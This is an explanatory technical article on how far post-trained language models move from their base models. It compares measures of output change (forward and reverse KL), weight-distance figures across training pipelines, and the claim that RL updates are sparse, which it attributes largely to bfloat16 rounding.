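# How far post-trained language models move from their base models

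## What does it mean for a model to move away from its base?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or work through a problem before giving a result. These behaviours come mainly from post-training, which is all the later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant or a reasoning model.

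Post-training normally keeps the network's architecture and changes only its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers can therefore compare the post-trained model directly with its base and measure how far it has moved. Distance can mean several things, and a model can be close to its base in one sense and far from it in another.

### From raw text to an assistant

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of the usual training sequence because its developers released the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The developers then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion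 tokens to teach it to handle long documents.

Only then did post-training begin. For the reasoning version it had three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to reproduce about 2.3 million example answers.
- Preference optimisation used 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) had the model attempt roughly 100,000 prompts and rewarded the attempts that scored well.

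Training the base version of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

Mid-training is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and long-context work, while keeping the general ones. The model usually still just predicts the next token, but the text often includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like material before post-training starts.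 "The base" may mean the checkpoint before or after mid-training.

The order of the later stages also varies. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on 1.9 trillion. From that checkpoint, the team used RL to train five specialist models for search, tool use and other domains, merged their weights into one model, and applied SFT last to fix the remaining gaps. The SFT stage used 330 billion tokens, more than three times as many as all of Olmo 3's mid-training, so post-training is no longer always a small stage. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant of Olmo 3 with RL directly on the base model, without SFT.

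### Who writes the training text

SFT and RL differ most in where their training answers come from. In SFT, the answers are fixed in advance and come from outside the model. People can write them, but other language models wrote most of those used for Olmo 3's reasoning model. QwQ-32B wrote solutions in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 wrote chat and safety answers. The preference pairs also came from outside the model. A large Qwen 3 model produced the better answer in each pair, and a very small one produced the worse.

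In RL, the model is trained on text it generates itself. Suppose it attempts a math problem eight times and a program finds three of the answers correct. RL with this kind of checker is called RLVR, or RL with verifiable rewards. In a simple version, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, so a correct answer scores 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

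Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives next to each other. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Researchers call π the policy, which simply means the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. Then:

- SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over answers y from an outside source.
- RL minimises the average of −A(x,y) · log π(y|x) over answers y from π itself, where A is the above- or below-average score.

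The second kind of training is on-policy: the model learns from outputs sampled from its current version, so training cannot reinforce an answer the model never produces. SFT can pull the model towards text it would almost never have written. In practice the two overlap somewhat, because SFT can also use the model's own outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested one form of SFT that used the starting model's own correct answers and another that collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

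### Three places to look for change

The most direct way to compare the models is to subtract the base model's weights from the post-trained model's, entry by entry, and compare the size of the difference with the size of the base weights. This requires no prompts or sampling. But a large difference in weights doesn't always change what the network computes. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their connections, would change nearly every entry in the affected matrices without changing any predictions.

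A second method is to give both models the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. This comes closest to what a user would notice, but the result depends on the text. Two models may make similar predictions on encyclopedia articles but different ones on a request for medical advice.

Besides weights and outputs, researchers can compare the two models' activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next while the network processes a text. This comparison can show whether the post-trained model still organises its inputs as the base did, even where the two choose different words. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to stop models from forgetting old skills sought to limit changes to parameters, internal features and outputs.

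Many papers use "base" for whatever model an experiment started from, so comparing their figures can mislead readers. The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* start from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. A distance measured from that model covers only one further round of training and omits the earlier change from the original base.

### KL divergence by hand

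For output probabilities the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It compares two distributions P and Q by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over outcomes drawn from P:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here, reverse KL means KL(post-trained || base), and forward KL means KL(base || post-trained). KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In a simple example with a vocabulary of three tokens, post-training has made the model more likely to output "Yes" after a certain prompt.

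| Next token | Base | Post-trained | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.529 | −0.294 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.134 | +0.597 |
| Maybe | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.023 | +0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.372 nats | 0.533 nats |

For example, the first entry in the reverse column is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.50). The totals differ because each direction weights the same log-ratios by a different model's probabilities.

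The gap between forward and reverse KL can grow very large. If post-training cuts "Maybe" further, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and gives the spare probability to "No", reverse KL barely changes, to 0.39 nats, while forward KL rises to 0.95. If "Maybe" fell to exactly zero, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would still be 0.39. In the opposite case, the base gives a token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the post-trained model chooses it half the time, with the probabilities of all other tokens shrinking in proportion. Reverse KL is then about 2.8 nats and forward KL about 0.7.

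Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to what post-training has removed, and reverse KL to what it has added. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the field's usual terms for this difference. It calls forward KL "mode-covering" because it penalises a policy for giving too little probability to anything the reference model supports, and reverse KL more "mode-seeking" because it discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model.

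Papers use both directions of KL divergence, and values in one direction cannot be compared directly with values in the other. Shenfeld and colleagues report forward KL. Many RL objectives include a penalty on reverse KL to keep the policy close to its starting model, although Ettinger and colleagues dropped that penalty for Olmo 3 to allow freer updates. The meaning of "forward" and "reverse" also depends on which distribution the policy is compared with. Chen and colleagues describe SFT as minimising forward KL and RL as minimising reverse KL, but they compare the policy with the ideal policy for the task. Their statement describes the target of training and does not by itself give the distance from the base.

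### How much is a nat?

Best-of-n sampling provides a reference point for measuring how far a model has moved from its base. It draws n answers from a model, scores them with a reward function, and keeps the best. This defines a new policy without changing any weights, and the new policy's reverse KL from the original has a simple formula.

Each possible answer can be given a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its reward. If every answer is individually unlikely, u is spread evenly under the original model, while the percentile of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives log n − (n−1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 1.8 for n = 16, and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. When n is large, each doubling adds slightly less than 0.7 nats, so even a few nats represent heavy selection.

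The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 earns the higher reward. Selection can at most make the answer always 1, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, away from the original, however large n becomes. The formula is close to exact when n draws are very unlikely to repeat an answer, as with long free-form text. It can badly overstate the movement when a prompt allows only a few short replies.

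The measured distance also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n on forward KL for best-of-n selection. At n = 16, this bound is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for reverse KL. The forward figure is larger because choosing the best of 16 answers makes poor answers extremely rare, and forward KL gives heavy weight to that drop in probability.

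All these figures describe whole answers, whereas many experiments report KL per token. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add up, and whole-answer KL is the sum of the per-token values, averaged over answers sampled from the first distribution. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which by the best-of-n formula corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000 answers. Best-of-16 selection among 1,000-token answers amounts to less than 0.002 nats per token. The difference between the two measures is larger for reasoning models, because their answers are longer. Ettinger and colleagues allowed Olmo 3 up to 32,768 tokens per answer in their tests, and at 0.01 nats per token an answer of that length would accumulate more than 300 nats. A KL figure therefore means little unless the report also gives the length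 of the answers and says whether the figure is a sum or an average.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the interest in these distances goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

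"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no RL. Crowd workers then compared its replies to 300 new prompts with those of commercial models from April 2023. They judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%.

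The experiment measured which answers people preferred, not how far the weights or probabilities had moved. "Alignment" in that paper mostly means the ability to respond as a helpful assistant, which is narrower than the dependable good conduct the word suggests in AI safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malevolent. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

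Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observe that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, which has kept the hypothesis in dispute. Still, if post-training merely selects among things the base model could already do, one would expect it to change the model only slightly, so people read a small distance as a sign that alignment is shallow. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) starts from the related worry that jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) can easily strip alignment away. Beirami and colleagues read a small KL divergence more favourably, as a sign that the original model's capabilities have largely survived.

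## How far do the weights move?

One can treat each model's weights as a single very long list of numbers. The difference between the two lists then has a length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, known as the Frobenius norm. Dividing it by the norm of the base weights gives the relative weight distance:

r = ‖W_post − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

At r = 0.01, a weight of typical size has changed by about 1%. For two unrelated models of the same overall size, r would be about 1.4, because long vectors of unrelated numbers are almost at right angles to each other.

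Some papers report the cosine of the angle between the two lists instead. Suppose the base weights have length 1 and post-training moves them by 0.13 at right angles to their original direction. The base weights and the move form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new weights form its long side, with length √(1 + 0.13²) = 1.0084. The cosine is 1/1.0084, or about 0.99.

A small move of size r lowers the cosine by only about r²/2. A move of 0.01 leaves it at 0.99995, and even a move of 0.29 leaves it at 0.96. A cosine above 0.99 can therefore make the weights seem closer than they are, since it allows a right-angled move of up to 0.14. Cosine also doesn't detect uniform scaling, so multiplying every weight by 1.13 is a move of 0.13 but leaves the cosine at exactly 1.

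### Twenty-nine training steps

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured released checkpoints from 12 post-training pipelines, using models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They pooled the seven large weight matrices in every layer and calculated r for 29 training steps. Each distance in the table covers only the step named. DPO is a form of preference optimisation.

| Starting checkpoint | SFT | Training after SFT | RL without SFT |
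|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Klear-Reasoner) | 0.290 | RL 0.002 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | DPO and RL 0.002 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.192 | RL 0.001; another RL run 0.005 | – |
| MiMo-7B-Base | 0.189 | RL 0.003 | 0.002 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.073 | DPO 0.002; DPO and RL 0.002 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.038 | DPO 0.007 | – |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.030 | RL 0.002 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Eurus-2) | 0.024 | RL 0.001 | 0.001 |
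| Llama 3 8B | 0.019 | RL 0.001 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (other pipeline) | 0.006 | DPO 0.0003 | 0.001; 0.005 |
| Qwen3-14B (UniReason) | 0.084 | – | 0.0825 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (web-research agent) | – | – | 0.081 |

SFT distances range from 0.006 to 0.29, and the four largest are all for models trained to reproduce reasoning. The steps after SFT are far smaller, between 0.0003 and 0.007. Qi and colleagues report that these steps are 0.004 to 0.17 times as large as the total move from the base. The highest ratio is for Mistral, which had a fairly large DPO step after a modest round of SFT. For OLMo 3, DPO and RL together moved the weights less than 1% as far as SFT did.

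When two weight changes are perpendicular, their lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so a small later change adds almost nothing to the total distance. For example, an SFT move of 0.248 followed by a perpendicular move of 0.002 leaves the weights 0.24801 from the base. The distance between a base model and a finished reasoning model therefore comes mostly from SFT.

RL can move the weights very little even when it is applied directly to a base model. Starting from the same MiMo base, RL moved the weights by 0.002 and SFT by 0.189. SFT can also make small changes, and the smallest in the table, 0.006, is just above the largest ordinary RL change, 0.005. These pipelines differ in their data, learning rates and length of training, so the table shows how far the weights moved as developers used each method, which may not be how far each method needs to move them.

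Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made a closer comparison by giving SFT and RL the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. They used a slightly different measure, the gap ratio:

σ = Σ|W_base − W_post| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_post|)

σ is roughly half the relative weight distance when the changes are spread evenly, because its denominator counts both models' weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, σ was 0.00143 after RL and 0.00347 after SFT, a ratio of 2.4. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.00136 after RL and 0.00944 after SFT, a ratio of 6.9. By comparison, SFT moved MiMo's weights nearly a hundred times as far as RL did.

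Much of the gap in the 29-step table therefore probably comes from how heavily developers apply SFT. Even the matched runs do not isolate the effect of the training objective, because their learning rates may have differed despite the equal number of steps, and the SFT answers came from another model.

### Measuring from the wrong checkpoint

Two RL entries in the table, 0.0825 for the mathematics model UniReason and 0.081 for the web-research agent, are about 16 times the next-largest RL step. Qi and colleagues appear to have subtracted the wrong checkpoint in both cases.

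Alibaba's naming makes it easy to confuse base and post-trained models. In the Qwen2.5 family, a plain name such as Qwen2.5-7B means the base model, but in Qwen3 a plain name means the post-trained model, and the base model's name ends in "-Base".

Qi and colleagues measured how far UniReason's weights had moved from Qwen3-14B. UniReason's developers, Huan, Li and colleagues, describe training Qwen3-14B-Base once with SFT and once with RL in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), though their introduction shortens the name to Qwen3-14B. The model cards, which the ReasoningTransferability account published with the weights, also disagree. The card for the RL version gives the base only as "qwen3-14b", while the card for an SFT version, *UniReason Qwen3 14B think SFT* (2025), names Qwen3-14B-Base.

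The weights themselves are better evidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared the RL model with Qwen3-14B-Base and found 68.3% of its stored weights unchanged. So many values would be very unlikely to match by chance if training had started from a checkpoint 8% away.

Correcting the reference also makes sense of a second result in the *GRRR* data. Qi and colleagues found that UniReason's SFT and RL updates pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.003 to 0.146 for other pairs of models trained separately from a shared base. They concluded that choosing SFT or RL barely affects the direction of the update when data and compute are matched.

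A wrong reference would produce the same result. Measured from Qwen3-14B, both updates contain one long shared stretch, from Qwen3-14B back to Qwen3-14B-Base, plus the short move that each kind of training really made. Suppose RL's own move is negligible, so that the shared stretch is 0.0825 long, and SFT's own move is perpendicular to it. Then:

- SFT's own move is √(0.084² − 0.0825²), or about 0.016.
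- The cosine between the two measured updates is 0.0825/0.084, or about 0.98.

The predicted cosine matches the measured one, so the near-identical directions are no evidence that SFT and RL change a model in the same way.

The web-research agent's distance of 0.081 has the opposite problem, because it includes the changes Alibaba made to turn Qwen3-8B-Base into Qwen3-8B. Qi and colleagues measured the distance from the base, but the agent's developers, Cao, Li and colleagues, report in *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) that they started from Qwen3-8B. They also used that model's thinking mode, a product of post-training, to sort the training problems by difficulty.

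Without these two entries, no RL step in the table exceeds 0.005. Judging roughly from the misplaced measurements, Alibaba's own post-training of Qwen3 seems to have moved the weights by about 0.08 at both sizes. A simple precaution would be to measure a model against every plausible parent and check which is closest.

### From base to chat model

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured how far the weights moved over developers' complete post-training, from base model to released chat model, for eight pairs in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. For each block (one layer of the network, with its attention and feed-forward parts), Wang averaged the distances of all the matrices and vectors, so a short vector counted as much as a matrix with millions of entries. The figures are therefore only roughly comparable with those of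 Qi and colleagues.

The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99 in all eight pairs. Average distances ranged from 0.006 for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B, slightly above the 0.13 limit in the study's abstract. Smaller models tended to move further. Qwen2.5 moved by 0.045 at 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.015 at 7 billion. The individual figures are not very exact, since an appendix lists Mistral 7B v0.3 at 0.016 instead of 0.006.

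Despite this closeness, almost no tensor (a stored array, such as one weight matrix) was identical before and after post-training. Wang found no identical tensors among the 291 in Llama 3.1 8B and two among the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B, both small bias vectors. But changing a single entry makes a tensor different, so many individual weights could still have stayed the same.

Wang links the larger distances to heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 29-step table gives little support for that, because most of the distance there came from SFT and very little from RL. Wang acknowledges that the eight pairs also differ in architecture and data.

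Post-training does not always keep the cosine above 0.99. In Wang's own measurements, the first Gemma 2B chat model was 0.61 from its base, and Klear-Reasoner's SFT distance of 0.29 corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.96.

### A coding model much further away

As a contrast, the study includes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has a cosine of only 0.64 with the general Qwen2.5 base and a distance of 0.83. According to the model's technical report, its developers started from Qwen2.5-7B, continued pretraining it on a large, mostly code corpus, and then applied SFT. The conference abstract of *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* describes the model as independently trained, but the full text corrects this.

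The cosine of 0.64 already suggests a shared origin, because it is far too high for two unrelated networks. There is no reason to expect networks trained from separate random starting points to put their hidden units in the same order. When Wang shuffled the hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, without changing what the block computes, the cosine between the block's feed-forward weights and those of the chat model fell from about 1 to 0.002.

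Three other coding and mathematics models built on Qwen2.5 had cosines between 0.53 and 0.75. Wang lists their distances as 0.30 to 0.47, which looks too low, since two models whose weights have a cosine of 0.7 must be at least 0.7 apart. The distances would fit the cosines if Wang had divided by the sum of both models' norms, as Wang seems to have done in the study's control experiments. Under the usual definition, the distances would be about twice as large.

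Continued pretraining thus moved the coding model's weights about 55 times as far as Alibaba's chat training moved those of Qwen2.5-7B. If mid-training moves weights on a roughly similar scale, choosing a base from before or after mid-training could affect the measured distance more than all of post-training does. Three of the pipelines in the 29-step table start from Qwen2.5-Math models, so their distances exclude the earlier move from the general base to the math base.

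### What the norm cannot tell

The Frobenius norm counts changes of the same size equally wherever they occur, but some weights matter much more than others. Wang blended the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B back towards the base, one block at a time, and measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. Changing the last block raised the prediction loss by up to 2.76 nats and changing the first raised it by 0.15, while the middle blocks had almost no effect. All the blocks had moved similar distances from the base, between 0.12 and 0.17.

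Parts of an update that have equal norms can also differ in importance. Qi and colleagues separately removed two such parts from Klear-Reasoner's SFT update, and the model's mathematics score fell by 4.3 points in one case and 15.2 in the other.

A larger change in the weights does not guarantee a larger gain in performance. The Eurus-2 project applied both SFT and RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In tests by Qi and colleagues, SFT moved the weights by 0.024, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.8 to 35.0. RL moved the weights by 0.001 and raised the score to 42.1.

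Wang found a correlation of 0.82 between distance and improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correlation is based on eight models that differ in many other ways, and Wang warns against reading much into it.

Wang used the similarity between models to save memory by having a chat model share blocks with its base. For Mistral, all 32 blocks came from the base, and the chat model kept only its own input embeddings, final normalisation and output layer. This modified model scored 101% of the original chat model's result on MMLU. But MMLU can barely distinguish the chat model from its base, so the score is little evidence of whether the modified model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests.

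Like shuffling units, scaling up some values inside a block and scaling down the weights applied to them adds distance without changing the output. In Wang's tests, this made the measured distance in the attention weights 7 to 23 times larger.

Some of the measured distance may be noise. If training nudges every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at random, most of the nudges cancel when the matrix multiplies an input. The effect on the output is typically 64 (the square root of 4,096) times smaller than a coordinated change of the same norm could produce.

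Repeating a training run with a different random seed would help separate chance from learning. The closest comparison in *GRRR* is between different RL runs from the same checkpoint. Their updates were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.037. But the runs used different recipes, and Qi and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from chance.

Rounding also complicates the RL measurements, because developers usually store weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Rounding a full set of more precise weights to this format moves them by a relative distance of about 0.0015, which is as large as several of the RL distances in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that the format can also hide very small updates, because a weight that has moved by less than half the gap to the next value rounds back to its old value.

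## Does reinforcement learning leave most weights untouched?

Besides measuring how far the weights moved as a group, researchers can count how many of them changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after RL and found that most of their weights were the same. They call the unchanged share the update sparsity:

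update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights ÷ total number of weights)

Two stored values counted as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵, which allows for limited numerical precision. Update sparsity is the share of weights that stayed equal by this test. A model with an update sparsity of 80% still uses all its weights, but 80% of them have the values they had before reinforcement learning.

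### Ten models before and after

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten pairs of checkpoints from before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. They count preference optimisation, such as DPO, as RL, and six of the ten pairs are of this kind. Another pair is DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model, where about 8,000 steps of RL, with no other training in between, left 86.0% of the weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three pairs they examined.

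The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed entries. But the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations inside the network, hardly changed.

The updates were also nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and in four models the update matrices averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. A sparse matrix can have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 4,096, although only one in 4,096 of its entries is nonzero. Rank counts weak directions the same as strong ones, so the update may still be stronger in some directions than in others.

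Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that RL trains a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights "effectively inert". From checkpoints saved during one run of an RL method called PRIME, they estimated that about 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their old values, and 20% ended with different values. They attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself.

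### Training the changed weights alone

If the changed weights account for the full effect of training, training only those weights should be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO and PRIME. After a full training run, they identified every weight that had changed. They then retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, updating only those weights.

The restricted models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained version, and the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8. In the restricted DPO model, 94.0% of the weights matched those from the full run, as did 90.5% in the restricted PRIME model.

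Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights had not changed in the full run either. If 81% of the weights lay outside the DPO subnetwork and 77% outside the PRIME subnetwork, as in the released models, then only about 68% of the retrained weights for DPO and 59% for PRIME reached the same values as in the full run. All the weights agreed within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but that is ten times the original tolerance.

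A fair test also needs a comparison with weights picked at random. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. On two sets of competition problems, accuracy peaked at 35.5% with full training and at 35.1% when they trained only the weights that full training had changed. Training an equally large random set reached 32.9%, so the choice of weights helped, but by less than three points.

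The choice of which weights to train matters more when the set is very small. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) ranked the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model before training by how strongly changing each one affects the model's output probabilities. Training only the top 0.1% with RL produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and training only the top 5% produced 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. A small subset can therefore be enough for learning, but this does not mean that ordinary RL changes only such a subset.

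### What bfloat16 rounds away

The main challenge to the subnetwork account is that bfloat16 rounding can hide very small updates. The format has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) and 2⁻⁵ (0.03125), where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. The closest available value is 0.02002, and an update has to move the weight from there by more than about 0.00006 to change the stored value.

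A single RL step is far smaller than that. Developers usually train language models with a version of the optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's gradient (the direction and strength of its push from training) by a running average of the gradient's recent size. A step therefore moves most weights by roughly the learning rate, whether their gradients are large or small. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which Zhu and colleagues used for their own RL runs, it would take about 60 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of this weight.

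If the only copy of the weights is in bfloat16, each small update is lost immediately. Most training set-ups instead keep a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model processes text. Small updates can then add up in the master copy until they change the rounded one.

If rounding produces the sparsity, storing the weights at higher precision or taking larger update steps should remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training in bfloat16 gave sparse updates, while the same training in float32 gave equal performance and no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues kept the storage format and raised the learning rate, and the sparsity largely disappeared.

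Low learning rates make RL's updates look sparse, which may also explain part of the contrast with SFT. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) notes that developers typically use lower learning rates for RL because large updates can destabilise it. In the paper's experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

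The number of weights that RL changes also depends on the optimiser. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried RL with plain stochastic gradient descent, which makes each step proportional to the gradient. For Qwen3-8B, a version of Adam changed about 9% of the weights and plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%, but their average scores on six tests were almost the same, at 69.5 and 70.0. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

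### Nearly every weight moves

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on mathematics with RL, and tracked both the gradients and the weights after rounding to bfloat16. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the rounded values did not change.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves most weights untouched. Training produces updates for almost every weight, but comparing stored checkpoints shows only the updates that survived rounding. Rounding would also explain why layer-normalisation weights barely change. They are typically much larger than other weights, and bfloat16 values are spaced more widely at larger magnitudes, so small updates are more easily lost. Neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart in the range from 1 to 2, which is 64 times the spacing near 0.02.

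Whether RL leaves most weights unchanged matters to engineers in practice, because large RL systems often train the model on some machines and generate its answers on others, so the trainer has to keep sending out new weights. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent only the stored values that had changed. With compression, this cut the data sent by a factor of about 60 to 100, and the receiving machines could still rebuild the model exactly.

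Hu and colleagues also compared number formats on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, measuring how many weights changed from one transfer to the next in each format. FP16 is another 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16, and FP8 is a coarser 8-bit format.

| Format | Weights changed per transfer |
|---|---|
| float32 (master copy) | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

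The training was the same in every row, but it changed nearly all the weights or fewer than one in a thousand, depending on the number format. In bfloat16, about 98% or more of the weights stayed the same from one transfer to the next in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

These figures describe one transfer, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after a whole training run. If each transfer changed a new random 0.6% of the weights, about 95% would have changed at least once after 500 transfers. Finished models usually keep many more than the remaining 5% of their old values, partly because the same weights keep changing. By the tenth transfer, more than 70% of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had changed before. Some of this repetition may come from weights close to a rounding boundary that flip back and forth across it.

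### Counting again

The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ causes a separate problem. The spacing between bfloat16 values shrinks with the size of the weight, and below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart. A small weight's stored value can therefore change while the weight still counts as unchanged, and an update of a given size changes the stored values of small weights most easily.

Mukherjee and colleagues give results for stricter tolerances in an appendix. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, sparsity falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for the model where it was highest, a 7-billion-parameter Eurus model trained with preference optimisation. It falls from 80.8% to 52.5% for a Mistral model trained with RL, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeekMath. Across the appendix's twelve checkpoints, sparsity at the stricter tolerance ranges from 50% to 88%.

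Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Different bfloat16 values are always further apart than that, so stored weights pass only if they are identical. By this test, 12 RL-trained models kept between 36% and 92% of their weights, while three SFT models kept between 0.6% and 18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but in some RL-trained models most of the weights changed. The lowest RL figures came from an especially long run.

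Even the new counts need some caution. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of weights were unchanged after RL. Yu and colleagues report 77.9% for the same training step, using the 10⁻⁵ tolerance. The tolerance alone probably cannot explain the 24-point gap, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that only about 5% of the weights in a Qwen model of this size are smaller than 0.0016. The two teams may have included different parts of the network or converted the stored files differently.

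Yu and colleagues also measured relative weight distance, so one can check whether sparsity adds any information beyond that distance. The table shows eight of their 13 comparisons.

| Training step | Relative weight distance | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, RL | 0.0004 | 88.0% |
| DeepScaleR, RL | 0.0007 | 77.9% |
| R1-Qwen, on-policy distillation | 0.0012 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy self-distillation | 0.0017 | 63.7% |
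| JustRL, RL | 0.0050 | 34.7% |
| R1-Qwen, SFT (first run) | 0.0072 | 29.0% |
| R1-Qwen, SFT (second run) | 0.0083 | 26.6% |
| Qwen-Math, SFT on another model's reasoning | 0.119 | 3.1% |

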